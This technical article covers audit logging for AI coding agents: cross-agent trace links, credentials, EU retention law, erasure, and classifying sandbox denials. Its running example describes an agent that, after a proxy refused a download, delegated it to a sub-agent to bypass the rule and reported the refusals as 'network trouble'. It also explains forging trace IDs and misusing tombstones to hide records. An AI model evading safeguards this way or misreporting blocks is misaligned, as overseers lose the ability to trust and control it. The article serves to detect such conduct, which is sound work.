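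A sub-agent may also run as a separate service, possibly at another company. Agent2Agent is an open protocol for handing tasks to such agents. Its messages can travel as ordinary web requests, which can carry the `traceparent` header. Each task also has its own ID, and a context ID groups related tasks. If the receiving service starts a new trace, the task ID is the best remaining link, so both sides should log it. If the sub-agent takes its work from a queue hours later, the sender has to store the trace context with the task.

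Bindschaedler and colleagues make the link harder to falsify. Their delegation field contains the hash of the matching event in the requesting agent's log, so nobody can later change that event without breaking the link.

### The joined records

With all of these links in place, the records for steps 4 to 7 look like this. All five rows belong to trace 8a3c.

| Step | Harness record | Span | Sandbox | Enforcement record | Outcome |
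|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Refused download | run-7731/0019 | 5e11 | sbx-a | proxy-2/5509, main agent's rule | Denied |
| 5. Mirror down | run-7731/0023 | 77c0 | sbx-a | proxy-2/5512 and 5513, main agent's rule | Allowed, then failed |
| 6. Blocked write | run-7731/0027 | 90de | sbx-a | kernel-a/88140 | Denied |
| 7. Delegation | run-7731/0031 | c3f8 | None | None | Started run-7732 |
| 7. Download | run-7732/0004 | d19b, parent c3f8 | sbx-b | proxy-2/5561, sub-agent's rule | Allowed, succeeded |

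An investigator who notices that the proxy gave two different verdicts for the same host can start from the successful download. The proxy's record 5561 leads to sandbox sbx-b, which leads to session run-7732. That session's first record points to the delegation in session run-7731, which also contains the refusal. None of these links depends on anything either agent wrote.

The trace ID makes the search faster because one query returns all five rows. If the sub-agent had started a new trace and there were no delegation record, the investigator would have only two requests for the same host a few minutes apart. That is suspicious, but two unrelated builds could easily need the same package.

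### Identifiers that an agent can change

An agent that runs commands can read its environment variables and set its own headers. It could copy another run's trace ID so that its download appears in that run's trace. It could also send the wrong trace ID by accident, by running a script that contains an example header from documentation. W3C warns that outside callers can forge trace IDs to make monitoring data unusable. A trace ID from inside the sandbox is therefore useful evidence of which run a request belongs to, but not proof.

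A credential issued for a single run is stronger evidence than a trace ID, which the agent can invent. Before the run starts, the launcher asks an identity service for a short-lived token, and the service records that the token belongs to run-7731 and user-318. The agent can't invent a valid token for another run. Every system that accepts the token logs its ID, but never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use it.

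An agent can still give its own token away. If the main agent passed its token to the sub-agent in step 7, the download would appear under the main agent's name. The sub-agent should have its own credential, with a reference to the agent that delegated the task. It's better still if neither agent holds a token. The proxy can identify the sandbox by its network connection and add the right token to the outgoing request. This requires the proxy to decrypt the agent's traffic, which makes the proxy a more attractive target for attackers. The approach is therefore most worthwhile for services where a stolen token could do serious damage.

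Many companies instead give all their agents the same key. Suppose 300 runs share a key for a package host, and the host reports that somebody used it at 09:16 to upload a malicious package. The host's log identifies the uploader only by the key. The company may be able to rule out some runs by time, but it can't rule out the rest without complete network logs for each of them. It also can't revoke one run's access without cutting off the other 299. Replacing the key afterwards doesn't help identify which run uploaded the package. Signing the records doesn't help either if the signing key is shared, because any of its holders could have made the signature. A shared credential played a part in OpenAI's July incident.

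### Ordering parallel calls

Suppose the agent had tried mirrors A, B and C at once in step 5, and the replies had arrived in the order B, C, A. The recorder has to log these events in some order, and a reader may mistake that order for cause and effect.

Sharif's draft requires an unbranched chain of records in each session. Its `parent_record_id` field is misleadingly named, because it identifies the previous record, even if that record didn't cause the new one. A separate field, `parent_call_id`, links each reply to its call, so one recorder can log all three requests and replies in a single chain.

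If the agent splits into parallel paths, the draft requires a new session for each path and a delegation record that refers to the child session. However, the draft doesn't list a child session ID among the fields for delegation records. Implementers have to add one, and two companies may well give it different names. The draft has no fields for a trace or span ID either.

The draft's ban on timestamps that go backwards also makes parallel work harder to log, because each timestamp shows when the event happened, not when it was recorded. If A's reply arrives after B's but reaches the recorder first, writing the records immediately would break the rule, so the recorder would have to wait briefly and sort them.

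The Flight Recorder instead sends all events through a single writer, which gives each one an increasing number. Calls that the agent issued together can also share a concurrency tag. If the log lists three tagged calls as B, C, A, the tag indicates that this is only the order in which the recorder observed them. The tag is optional, and parallel calls without it look sequential.

The rising number also shows the order of events only within its own log. Event 80 in one company's log could have happened before or after event 60 in another's. Computer scientists address this problem with vector clocks, which keep a counter for each participant and can show whether one event could have influenced another. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a plain counter. About 15% of the events in their synthetic tests ran in parallel, but none of the tests checked whether a reader could reconstruct the order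 correctly.

A single writer is simpler for one harness on one machine. Child sessions are better for sub-agents on other machines, which would otherwise have to wait for a remote writer before every record. The two designs work well together, with one writer and concurrency tags in each session and a child session for each sub-agent. Even then, the order between sessions is only partly known. The sub-agent's work in step 7 must come after the delegation and before the main agent receives the reply. If the main agent did something else in the meantime, the links don't show which happened first.

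### Retries

A retry can produce several records of one action, or make several actions look like one. In the July version of the Model Context Protocol, a client whose connection breaks before the response is complete must resend the request with a new ID, even though the server may already have carried out the first request. An investigator who sees two request IDs can't tell whether the model requested the action twice or the client resent it.

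When the harness retries a tool call, it should keep the original tool-call ID and add an attempt number. If the model issues the call again, that is a new tool call with a new ID. The log then shows whether the harness or the model retried, and how many times.

New credentials can also hide that one approval was used repeatedly. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, each repetition came with a new single-use token, so every token was valid and looked unused. The repetition is visible only if each record also contains the approval's ID.

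### Sampling and clock differences

Sampling can break the links between traces. If three components each keep 10% of traces and choose independently, all three keep the same trace only 0.1% of the time. The sampled flag helps them make the same choice, but components can ignore it and a caller can set it to anything. A recorder should ignore the flag and write every audit record. Some records will refer to spans that the tracing tool has thrown away, which is a good reason to store the links between actions in the audit log itself.

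Clocks on different machines also disagree. Suppose the harness started the command in step 4 at 09:14:07.100 and got the error back at 09:14:07.412, but the proxy logged the refusal at 09:14:04.300. By these timestamps, the proxy refused the request almost three seconds before the agent made it.

The refusal must have happened between the two times in the harness's log. If *p* is the time in the proxy's log, and *s* and *r* are the times when the harness started the command and received the result, then the difference between the clocks satisfies

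*p* − *r* ≤ (proxy clock − harness clock) ≤ *p* − *s*

The proxy's clock was therefore between 2.8 and 3.112 seconds slow. Each additional request that appears in both logs gives another range, and the true difference lies in all of them as long as neither clock has drifted much. This method works only for records the investigator has already joined by an identifier. Sharif also recommends synchronizing clocks over the network, monitoring their drift and comparing timestamps with those of outside tool servers.

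### Sessions that last for weeks

A coding session may stay open for weeks and include dozens of user requests. If the harness uses one trace for the whole session, a search for the trace ID returns everything the agent did. It's better to start a new trace for each user request and group the traces by session ID.

Tool servers need that session ID too. According to Agentpedia, the July version of MCP removed protocol-level sessions and made each request self-contained, so a server can no longer rely on the protocol to group an agent's requests. Credentials will also expire and change during a long session, so the identity service has to keep a history of which credential belonged to which run, and when.

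An agent's memory can link sessions in ways that no trace records. For example, an agent could save the host name from step 4 as "the place to get libparse" and use it in an unrelated build a month later. The record of that build needs the ID of the memory entry, and the entry needs a link to the session in which it was written. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep the source transcript for as long as the memory exists, so that the link still works.

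### When two organisations share no trace

If the sub-agent in step 7 belonged to another company, that company's systems might start a new trace for every request from outside. W3C allows this because a shared trace ID can help outsiders link requests and guess who made them. The first company's gateway may also replace its internal trace ID before the request leaves. A gateway that does this should keep a private table matching the old IDs to the new ones.

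The two companies can still compare what both of them handled. If they used Agent2Agent, both should have the task ID. Both can also hash the delegation message, and matching hashes show that they mean the same message without either company opening its log. The message should contain a unique ID, because otherwise two identical requests for libparse would have the same hash. Each company should hash the exact bytes it sent or received, but the hashes will still differ if a gateway changed the message on the way.

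A matching message doesn't show that the first company authorised the download. For delegation between companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token that specifies what the receiving agent may do. The second company can keep the token to show an auditor. Without a token, it has only its own record of what the first company's agent asked for.

In return, the first company needs a signed receipt from the second, sent before the work begins. Without one, if the delegation appears in the first company's log but not the second's, the first company can't tell whether the message was lost on the way or the second company deleted the record. To find out which hosts the sub-agent contacted or which rule allowed the download, the first company also needs the second company's proxy log, or a report from the package host that identifies the credential used.

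## Keeping and deleting records within the law

An investigator can follow these links only while the records exist. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, require companies to keep logs, and others, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), require them to delete personal data.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or remote facial recognition, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

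Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system both after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

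The Act doesn't prescribe hash chains, and Article 12 doesn't mention signatures or a file format, so an ordinary log file could satisfy the article's wording if it recorded the right events.

Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

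Both articles cover logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. It isn't clear whether this includes the log from a company's general network proxy, although that log had the strongest evidence of the workaround in the build run. A deployer should keep both logs for the same period, because otherwise links in one will point to records that have been deleted from the other.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, but left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.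 The Commission may relax Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

Many agents, probably including the coding agent in the build run, are not high-risk systems. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, but only in a list of codes for the technologies a testing body is qualified to assess. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk because of what it does, whether or not it is called an agent.

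### Errors in the Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's draft includes a checklist for complying with Article 12. Several of its legal claims are wrong, and so are its descriptions of two standards.

| Subject | Sharif's draft | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the logging duty | August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Source of the six-month minimum | Article 12(1) in one place, 12(3) in another | Articles 19(1) and 26(6) |
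| Conformity with recognised standards | Required by Article 12(2) | Not in Article 12 |
| Times of use, database, matches and verifiers | Listed as general requirements | Required only for remote biometric identification |
| Rule for credit institutions | Article 12(4) | Article 12 has no fourth paragraph |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system life cycle processes | AI system logging |
| prEN 18229-1 | General requirements for transparency | Logging |

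Sharif dated this revision 19 August 2026, more than three weeks after the Omnibus took effect. He gives ISO/IEC 24970 the title of a different standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). His checklist also maps the requirement to log the reference database to the agent's name, version and model, but that requirement refers to the database that a biometric system searches.

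The record format is still usable, and his recommendation to keep high-risk logs for 12 months exceeds the legal minimum. But a company shouldn't give the checklist to a regulator as evidence of compliance.

### Two unfinished logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems of all kinds. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and adds requirements based on the AI Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that neither was finished, as the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

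The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), now lists the international standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests but doesn't confirm that it has been published or soon will be. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European adoption, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned date for prEN 18229-1. If both dates hold, companies will have about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

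Following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. The German engineering association VDE describes prEN 18229-1 as intended to provide this presumption, but it has no special legal status until it is cited.

CEN's European draft is still useful for choosing a retention period. If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. It also defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing approval could count.

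### Why erasure conflicts with an unalterable log

Suppose the tests in step 3 of the build run used real customer data, and their output contained a customer's email address. The customer asks the company to erase it. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

The AI Act doesn't override this right. Under the current text of Article 2(7) in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two specific provisions, neither about logs. The six-month minimum also doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

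If the test output is inside a hash-chained record, removing the address breaks the chain, and a recomputed chain would not match any earlier anchor. An auditor would see the same evidence of tampering as if the company had deleted data to hide a crime.

### Keeping content outside the chain

The usual solution is to store the test output outside the chain, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do with all content, and keep only its hash in the record. The company can then delete the output without changing the record, and the chain still verifies.

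The record may still contain personal data, such as the identity of the user who requested the repair. Names and email addresses can also appear in file paths and web addresses. The recorder should replace these identifiers with pseudonyms before it writes the record. The company also needs an index of which records concern which people to find everything that an erasure request covers.

Deleting the content leaves its hash behind. If the content was short or predictable, someone could still guess it and check guesses against the hash, even though Sharif writes that such a hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data".

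In his payment example, the amount is readable, so an attacker who guesses the recipient can reproduce the hash of the tool's arguments. A UK account number has eight digits, so someone who knows the recipient's bank branch and the format of the arguments has 100 million candidates to try. With simplified arguments, the search would look like this:

```
SHA-256("amount=500;account=00000000")   no match
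SHA-256("amount=500;account=00000001")   no match
...
SHA-256("amount=500;account=41730925")   match
```

A single graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so it can finish the whole search in less than a tenth of a second. An email address can be almost as easy to find, because an attacker can start with a leaked customer list.

To prevent this, the recorder can combine the content with a long random value before hashing it:

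```
stored_hash = SHA-256( random_value || content )
```

The random value belongs in the same store as the content, and the company deletes both together. Until then, an auditor can check that the content matches the hash. Afterwards, an attacker who guesses the content can't confirm the guess without also guessing the random value.

If each hash includes a fresh random value, investigators can't search for a repeated account number by its hash. A keyed hash allows this search because the same account number gives the same result each time. But anyone with the key, including the operator, can still test guesses, so a keyed hash alone doesn't complete an erasure. The company could use a separate key for each person and destroy it on request, provided no copy remains. An auditor who needs a key to check one record can also test guesses against every other record that uses it. Random values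 are therefore the best way to protect content, and keyed hashes should be used only for the few identifiers that investigators need to search for.

### Destroying encryption keys

Deleting content is difficult when copies exist in backups or on write-once disks. A company can encrypt each record's content with a different key, keep the keys in a separate store that allows deletion, and destroy the record's key when someone requests erasure. The encrypted copies remain but are unreadable without the key.

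This fails if somebody can recreate the key. In the Flight Recorder, the batch keys themselves come from a single master secret:

```
batch_key = HKDF( master_secret, batch_id )
event_key = HKDF( batch_key, event_id )
```

HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, always gives the same result for the same inputs. If the company deletes one event key but keeps the master secret, it can derive the key again from the batch and event numbers. Destroying the master secret would prevent this only if the batch key was also gone, and it would make every other event unreadable too. The scheme still works for showing an auditor selected events, but not for erasing an individual event.

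To erase events by deleting their keys, the company needs an independent random key for each event. It can store these keys encrypted under a master key, as long as it can delete each one separately. Backups of the key store must also expire quickly, or a key deleted today will still be recoverable from last week's backup.

The Flight Recorder's log also contains a hash of the unencrypted content, so after the key is deleted, an attacker could still identify short or predictable content by hashing guesses and comparing them with the logged hash. Adding a random value to the content before hashing and encrypting it solves this problem too.

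One record can concern many people. If the test output lists 200 customers, destroying the record's key to erase one address also removes the evidence about the other 199. The recorder could encrypt each address separately, but only if it can detect addresses in arbitrary text. The GDPR doesn't state whether destroying a key counts as erasure, so a company should get legal advice before relying on this method alone.

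### Tombstones and how to misuse them

Sharif's draft uses tombstones, replacement records that take the place of deleted ones. Here is a simplified tombstone for the sub-agent's download in step 7, with invented values:

```json
{
  "record_id": "run-7732/0004",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:16:31.208Z",
  "action_type": "lifecycle",
  "action_detail": {
    "event": "record_deleted",
    "deletion_reason": "gdpr_art17",
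    "deleted_at": "2026-10-09T17:40:00Z",
    "original_action_type": "tool_call"
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "prev_hash": "51bd...",
  "tombstone_hash": "e07c..."
}
```

The next record in the chain contains the hash of the original, e07c. The tombstone has a different hash, so the verifier compares the next record with the `tombstone_hash` field and accepts the break.

An operator who wants to hide step 7 can create this tombstone without an erasure request. An intruder who can edit the log can do the same by copying e07c from the next record. Neither the chain nor a signature protects the tombstone's fields, so whoever writes it can also change the time or the original action type. The draft keeps the old signature, but a reader can no longer check it because it covers the destroyed content.

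The draft also sets every tombstone's outcome to "success". If a tombstone replaced the record of step 4, the proxy's refusal would disappear from a count of denied actions. The draft's verification steps don't mention tombstones, so a verifier that follows them literally would report every lawful erasure as tampering.

Some tombstones, the markers that replace deleted records, keep an unsalted hash of the full original content. Anyone who guesses the content can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results, which defeats the purpose of the erasure.

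If the content is stored outside the chain, the company rarely needs a tombstone. It can keep the original record, delete the content, and append a signed erasure record with the case number, the reason, exactly what it deleted and who approved the deletion. The original record still shows the actor, host, rule and outcome. If personal data gets into the chain by mistake, an auditor should accept a tombstone only when a matching erasure record exists and an outside anchor covers it.

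These measures expose unexplained deletions, but they can't prove that the stated reason for a deletion was true. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should therefore look at the content before approving its deletion. For example, a request to erase one email address doesn't justify deleting the record of which host the agent contacted.

### How long to keep the build run

No fixed legal minimum retention period clearly applies to the build run's records, but the GDPR requires the company to keep personal data no longer than necessary. The following plan is based on a judgement about what investigators are likely to need.

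| Part of the record | Keep for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors, hosts, rules, verdicts, outcomes and links, including the proxy's and kernel's records | 12 months | Security staff and auditors |
| Encrypted arguments, outputs and model reasoning | 90 days | An investigator, with a privacy officer's approval |
| Source and hash of each downloaded package | Until nobody uses the build, plus 12 months | Developers and security staff |
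| Old rule versions and approved exceptions | As long as any record refers to them | Security staff and auditors |
| Anchors and erasure records | As long as any record they cover exists | Anyone who verifies the log |

Storage costs do not justify shorter retention periods. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. The sensitive content is kept for the shortest time because leaking it could do the most harm. For a high-risk system, the 90 days would have to increase to at least six months.

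The company keeps the package record longest because a flaw in libparse might not be discovered for years, and the company would then need to know which builds contained it. This longer retention follows the European draft's reasoning about irreversible harm, although the draft doesn't require it here.

The team that runs the agent shouldn't hold the keys to the encrypted content, and the system should log every time someone reads that content. Managers shouldn't have general access either, since the log shows what each employee asked the agent to do. When a retention period ends, the company should delete whole sessions where it can and append a record of the deletion, so an auditor can tell a scheduled deletion from a missing session.

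A legal hold suspends deletion when the company expects a dispute or an investigation. Suppose the security team discovers the workaround on day 80, ten days before the encrypted content expires, and the company's lawyer issues a hold. It covers both agents' sessions, the matching proxy and kernel records, the two proxy rules and the credentials. The deletion software must check for holds before it removes a record or destroys a key, and the hold must apply to every system with relevant data, including backups. If only the harness's log is on hold, the proxy may still delete its record of the refusal on schedule.

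The hold should have a named owner and a review date, and normal deletion resumes when the owner lifts it. The hold should cover only the data the case needs. If the customer's erasure request arrives during the investigation, the company may have grounds to keep the proxy records for a legal claim, but it probably doesn't need the customer's email address to prove where the package came from.

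## Telling a policy denial from a runtime error

The agent in the build run reported steps 4 to 6 as "network trouble", although rules had stopped two of them. If the log repeats the agent's label, an investigator will look for a broken network and miss both denials. A log that records every failed command as a denial is also unhelpful, because most of those denials will be ordinary bugs.

### Seven outcomes

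To classify an action, an investigator needs to know whether a component evaluated a rule, which component did so, and whether the rule forbade the action. The action's result matters only if no rule forbade the action.

| Outcome | Did a component evaluate a rule? | Did the rule forbid the action? | What happened to the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes, or no rule applied | No | It worked |
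| Negative result | Yes, or no rule applied | No | It worked and returned an unwelcome answer |
| Runtime error | Yes, or no rule applied | No | It did not complete |
| Policy denial | Yes | Yes | The component blocked it |
| Policy evaluation failure | It tried but reached no decision | No verdict | A default blocked it or let it through |
| Escalated to a human | Yes | Not yet, because the rule leaves it to a person | It is waiting |
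| Unknown | No reliable evidence | No reliable evidence | Possibly anything |

Negative results are easy to mistake for errors because programs use the same exit codes for both. The Python test tool pytest exits with code 1 when it runs correctly and a test fails, and `cp` exits with code 1 when a runtime error or a denial stops it from copying a file.

A rate limit is a rule, so a request over the limit is a policy denial even if the same request would succeed a minute later. Ordinary file permissions are rules too. When the kernel stops an agent from writing to another user's file, the record should contain "policy denial" and name the file's permissions as the rule, so that readers can distinguish this from a refusal by the sandbox.

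When a system can't evaluate a policy, it can block the action or let it through. Commit messages in Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one developer's work, describe an example of blocking in Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. In July, Codex's process server gained the ability to ask its client whether to allow a network request. If the reply is late, malformed or missing, the server blocks the request. If a log recorded these blocks as denials, an outage of the policy service would look like a burst of forbidden requests.

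GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime did not properly enforce its network restrictions if the policy listed no allowed domains. An operator who left the list empty to block everything could have given the agent network access instead, and the log would have shown ordinary successful requests. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

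For escalations, the record has to identify who or what answered, because the reviewer may not be a person. Codex, for example, can be set to send approval requests to an automatic reviewer. Navigara lists a July fix for a bug in which a session with automatic review could silently switch to user review after a restart. Codex also refuses a request if the process waiting for the approval goes away. The log should record that case as "no answer", because nobody made a decision.

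### How each layer signals a refusal

Agents mostly learn about a refusal from an error code or message. Nearly all of these have an innocent explanation as well.

| Signal | How a rule can cause it | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP 401 | The server has revoked the credential | The credential is missing or has expired |
| HTTP 403 | The server or a proxy forbids the request | A badly configured server |
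| HTTP 404 | The server hides a resource from this caller | The resource doesn't exist |
| HTTP 5xx | A gateway blocks requests because its policy service is down | The server crashed or is overloaded |
| gRPC `PERMISSION_DENIED` | The service forbids the call | A badly configured service |
| gRPC `UNAVAILABLE` | A firewall refuses the connection | The service is down |
| `EACCES`, "Permission denied" | A sandbox rule or file permissions | A script isn't marked as executable |
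| `EPERM`, "Operation not permitted" | A sandbox rule or system-call filter | The operation needs administrator rights |
| `EROFS`, "Read-only file system" | The sandbox made a directory read-only | The kernel did so after a disk error |
| Process killed by `SIGSYS` | The sandbox's system-call filter | A filter that the program installed for itself |
| Timeout | A firewall silently drops the traffic | A slow network or dead server |

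A 403 is the clearest of the HTTP codes, but it doesn't identify which server refused the request. In step 4, `curl` asked the proxy to open a connection and got a 403 in reply. The package host never received a request, so the proxy must have refused. If the address had begun with `http` instead of `https`, `curl` would have sent the proxy the whole request to forward, and either the proxy or the package host could have sent the 403.

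The proxy might have returned a 504 for the dead mirror in step 5. `curl` would then have exited with code 56 again, and only the HTTP status in its error message would have differed.

gRPC separates refusals from outages in principle. `PERMISSION_DENIED` means that the caller may not do this, while `UNAVAILABLE` suggests a temporary problem and invites a retry. The distinction can get lost when a web proxy answers in place of the service. A gRPC client then translates the HTTP code, and the standard translation turns 429 (too many requests) into `UNAVAILABLE`, along with 502, 503 and 504. The agent's program would retry a request that the proxy had refused under a rate limit.

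When a sandbox blocks file access, the error depends on how the sandbox works. Linux's Landlock returns `EACCES`, macOS's Seatbelt returns `EPERM`, and writing to a directory that the sandbox has mounted read-only returns `EROFS`. If the sandbox leaves a directory out, programs get "No such file or directory", which looks like the result of a mistyped path.

Refusals can also occur where the agent reasonably expects access. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, explains that on macOS Codex keeps the `.git` and `.codex` directories read-only even inside a workspace the agent can otherwise write to. An agent that can edit source files will therefore fail when it tries to commit them, and the resulting `git` error is easy to mistake for a sign of a damaged repository.

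A Linux system-call filter (seccomp) can kill a process with the signal `SIGSYS`. On most machines, a shell reports this as exit code 159, which is 128 plus the signal's number, 31. Operators can instead set the filter to return an ordinary error code of their choice, which the agent then sees.

Silently dropped traffic is the hardest case because the agent gets no response. Firewalls drop packets to avoid giving information to attackers, but this precaution makes little sense between an operator's own agent and proxy. An explicit refusal ends the attempt at once and can include a reason.

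Tools behind the Model Context Protocol can fail in two ways. A protocol error means that the server couldn't process the request, for example because the tool's name is unknown. A tool error means that the tool ran into a problem, and it arrives inside an otherwise normal result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "result": {
    "isError": true,
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "403 Forbidden"}]
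  }
}
```

A policy denial can appear as either a protocol error or a tool error. A gateway might answer a forbidden call with a protocol error, or remove the tool from the agent's list so that a later call fails with "unknown tool". A tool error can contain a refusal, a crash or a list of failing tests, and the `isError` field is true in all three cases. A harness needs an agreed field for the policy decision because the wording of error messages varies from server to server.

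### Guessing from exit codes and error text

Codex has had to guess from such signals. When a command fails in its sandbox, a function called `is_likely_sandbox_denied` decides whether the sandbox caused the failure. According to a comment in the code, there is no "fully deterministic way to tell".

The function originally treated every failure as a denial unless the exit code was 127, which means "command not found". A code change titled *bug: sandbox denied error logs* replaced this with a narrower check:

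1. If there is no sandbox or the exit code is 0, the answer is no.
2. If the exit code is 2, 126 or 127, the answer is no, because shells use these codes for their own errors.
3. If the output contains "operation not permitted", "permission denied", "read-only file system", "seccomp", "sandbox" or "landlock", the answer is yes.
4. If the exit code indicates that the Linux filter killed the process with `SIGSYS`, the answer is yes.
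5. Otherwise, the answer is no.

*lha 1.0.2*, an agent package that reuses much of Codex's code, contains what looks like a later version. This version checks for the words before the exit codes and adds "failed to write file" to the list.

The order matters in step 6. Suppose `make install` ran a copying program that failed with "Read-only file system". GNU Make exits with code 2 whenever one of its commands fails, so the version in the code change would stop at the second rule and report that the sandbox wasn't responsible. The version in *lha* would match the error message first and correctly attribute the failure to the sandbox.

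The table applies all three versions to this command and a few others. The commands are invented, and the answers follow from the code.

| Command and result | What happened | Original | Code change | *lha* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, exit code 1 | Negative result | Denied | Not denied | Not denied |
| `curl`, exit code 56, "response 403" | Proxy refused | Denied | Not denied | Not denied |
| `curl`, exit code 56, "response 504" | Mirror down | Denied | Not denied | Not denied |
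| `make install`, exit code 2, "Read-only file system" | Sandbox refused | Denied | Not denied | Denied |
| `make install \| tail`, exit code 0 | Sandbox refused | Not denied | Not denied | Not denied |
| `git push`, exit code 128, "Permission denied (publickey)" | Remote server refused | Denied | Denied | Denied |

All three versions miss the blocked write when the agent pipes the output into `tail` to shorten it, as agents often do, because the shell then normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which succeeded. In the last row, all three misattribute a refusal by someone else's server to the sandbox. The word "sandbox" is an even weaker clue, since a failing test in a directory called `sandbox` would also produce a match.

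The `curl` rows apply to a separate proxy like the one in the build run. When Codex's own managed proxy blocks a request, Codex handles the block through another route.

The check also misses any denial printed after the first mebibyte of an output stream, because *lha* keeps only that much of each stream. It misses processes that the filter kills directly too, because the code returns a separate "signal" error before the check runs. The fourth rule therefore works only when a shell has translated the signal into an exit code.

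These mistakes can also lead users to grant permissions they shouldn't. Vaughan says Codex can respond to a suspected denial by asking for approval and rerunning the command with wider permissions. In the `git push` example, the user would grant permissions that can't fix the problem. A malicious install script could also deliberately print "operation not permitted" and exit with code 1. The harness might then offer to rerun it with fewer restrictions, and a user who trusts the message would agree.

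Mistaking a policy denial for a runtime error can make an agent give up. A February 2026 Codex commit message, preserved in *Agent IDE*, described errors such as "Could not resolve host: index.crates.io", which the agent could treat as temporary failures even though the sandbox had probably caused them. OpenAI changed the agent's instructions to tell it to request approval when a host lookup or package download fails. That probably helps in a sandbox with no network access, but a real outage at a package registry will now produce approval requests too.

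The check is still reasonable for its original purpose of deciding whether to offer the user another attempt, but it can't establish whether the kernel denied the operation. An audit log can record the check's result as "suspected denial", preferably with the exit code and the words that triggered that result.

### Recording the decision where it happens

More reliably, the enforcement point can write a decision event when it evaluates a rule. The harness or a later investigator then joins the event to the tool call by identifier. The proxy's "deny" for step 4 records the denial directly, so nobody has to infer it from exit code 56.

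For agent sandboxes on developers' machines, Docker's *Audit logs* describes a record for each request that a policy decides. Docker's *Audit record reference* puts policy decisions, such as allow, deny or consent, in an "evaluation" category and the outcomes of actions that then run in an "execution" category. This is a good arrangement because a denied request and a crashed program can't end up in the same field. A record can include the host, file or tool, the name of the rule and, for denials, the reason. However, its `audit_session_id` identifies a session of Docker's background service, so it can't be used as the ID of an agent's run.

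Codex has been moving in the same direction. Navigara reproduces three relevant changes:

- On 30 July 2026, OpenAI gave file denials and network blocks a common event format. Programs that read the logs previously had to parse different output for each kind of sandbox.
- On 14 August, it began forwarding the decisions of proxies on remote machines to the controlling process, which adds session details that it trusts.
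- On 2 September, it added events for process starts, failed starts, sandbox denials and exits, each linked to the tool call that started the process.

The July change classifies file denials by reason and keeps a short excerpt of the command's output, but it doesn't alter how Codex detects denials. This suggests that a structured event can still contain a guess. A recorder should add a field showing whether the verdict came from the enforcement point or from error text.

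The September events leave out arguments, file paths and error text. That protects private data, but an investigator who finds a denial would need another record to learn which file the agent tried to write.

### When decision events go missing

OpenAI describes the forwarded proxy decisions as "best-effort" and reserves capacity so that audit messages can't hold up control messages, so an event can be lost. If a command fails and the log contains no denial, the investigator can rule out a denial only if the enforcement point never drops events or at least counts those it drops.

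Kernel denials can be even harder to collect. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces the limits on every shell command and its child processes. The denial therefore happens outside the harness, which must somehow retrieve the information.

On macOS, the version of the sandbox runtime that Anthropic released in 2025 read violations from the system log. On Linux, it used a tool called bubblewrap, which doesn't report violations, so developers had to trace system calls with a separate program to find them.

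The sandboxing library *nono 0.63.0* can record the path, access type and reason for a denial. On macOS it recovers what it can from the system log, because Seatbelt doesn't send denials back to the supervising program, whereas Linux's seccomp can. According to a comment in the code of *nono-cli 0.64.1*, the live log stream may miss events depending on timing. The program can search older log entries as a fallback.

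*koda-sandbox 0.3.0* keeps violations in a fixed-size list in memory and drops the oldest when the list is full. If a crash elsewhere in the program makes the list unusable, the library doesn't record the violation. Its developer considers a lost entry "far less bad than panicking the inference loop". Such a list is adequate for giving the model feedback on its last command, but not for audit logging.

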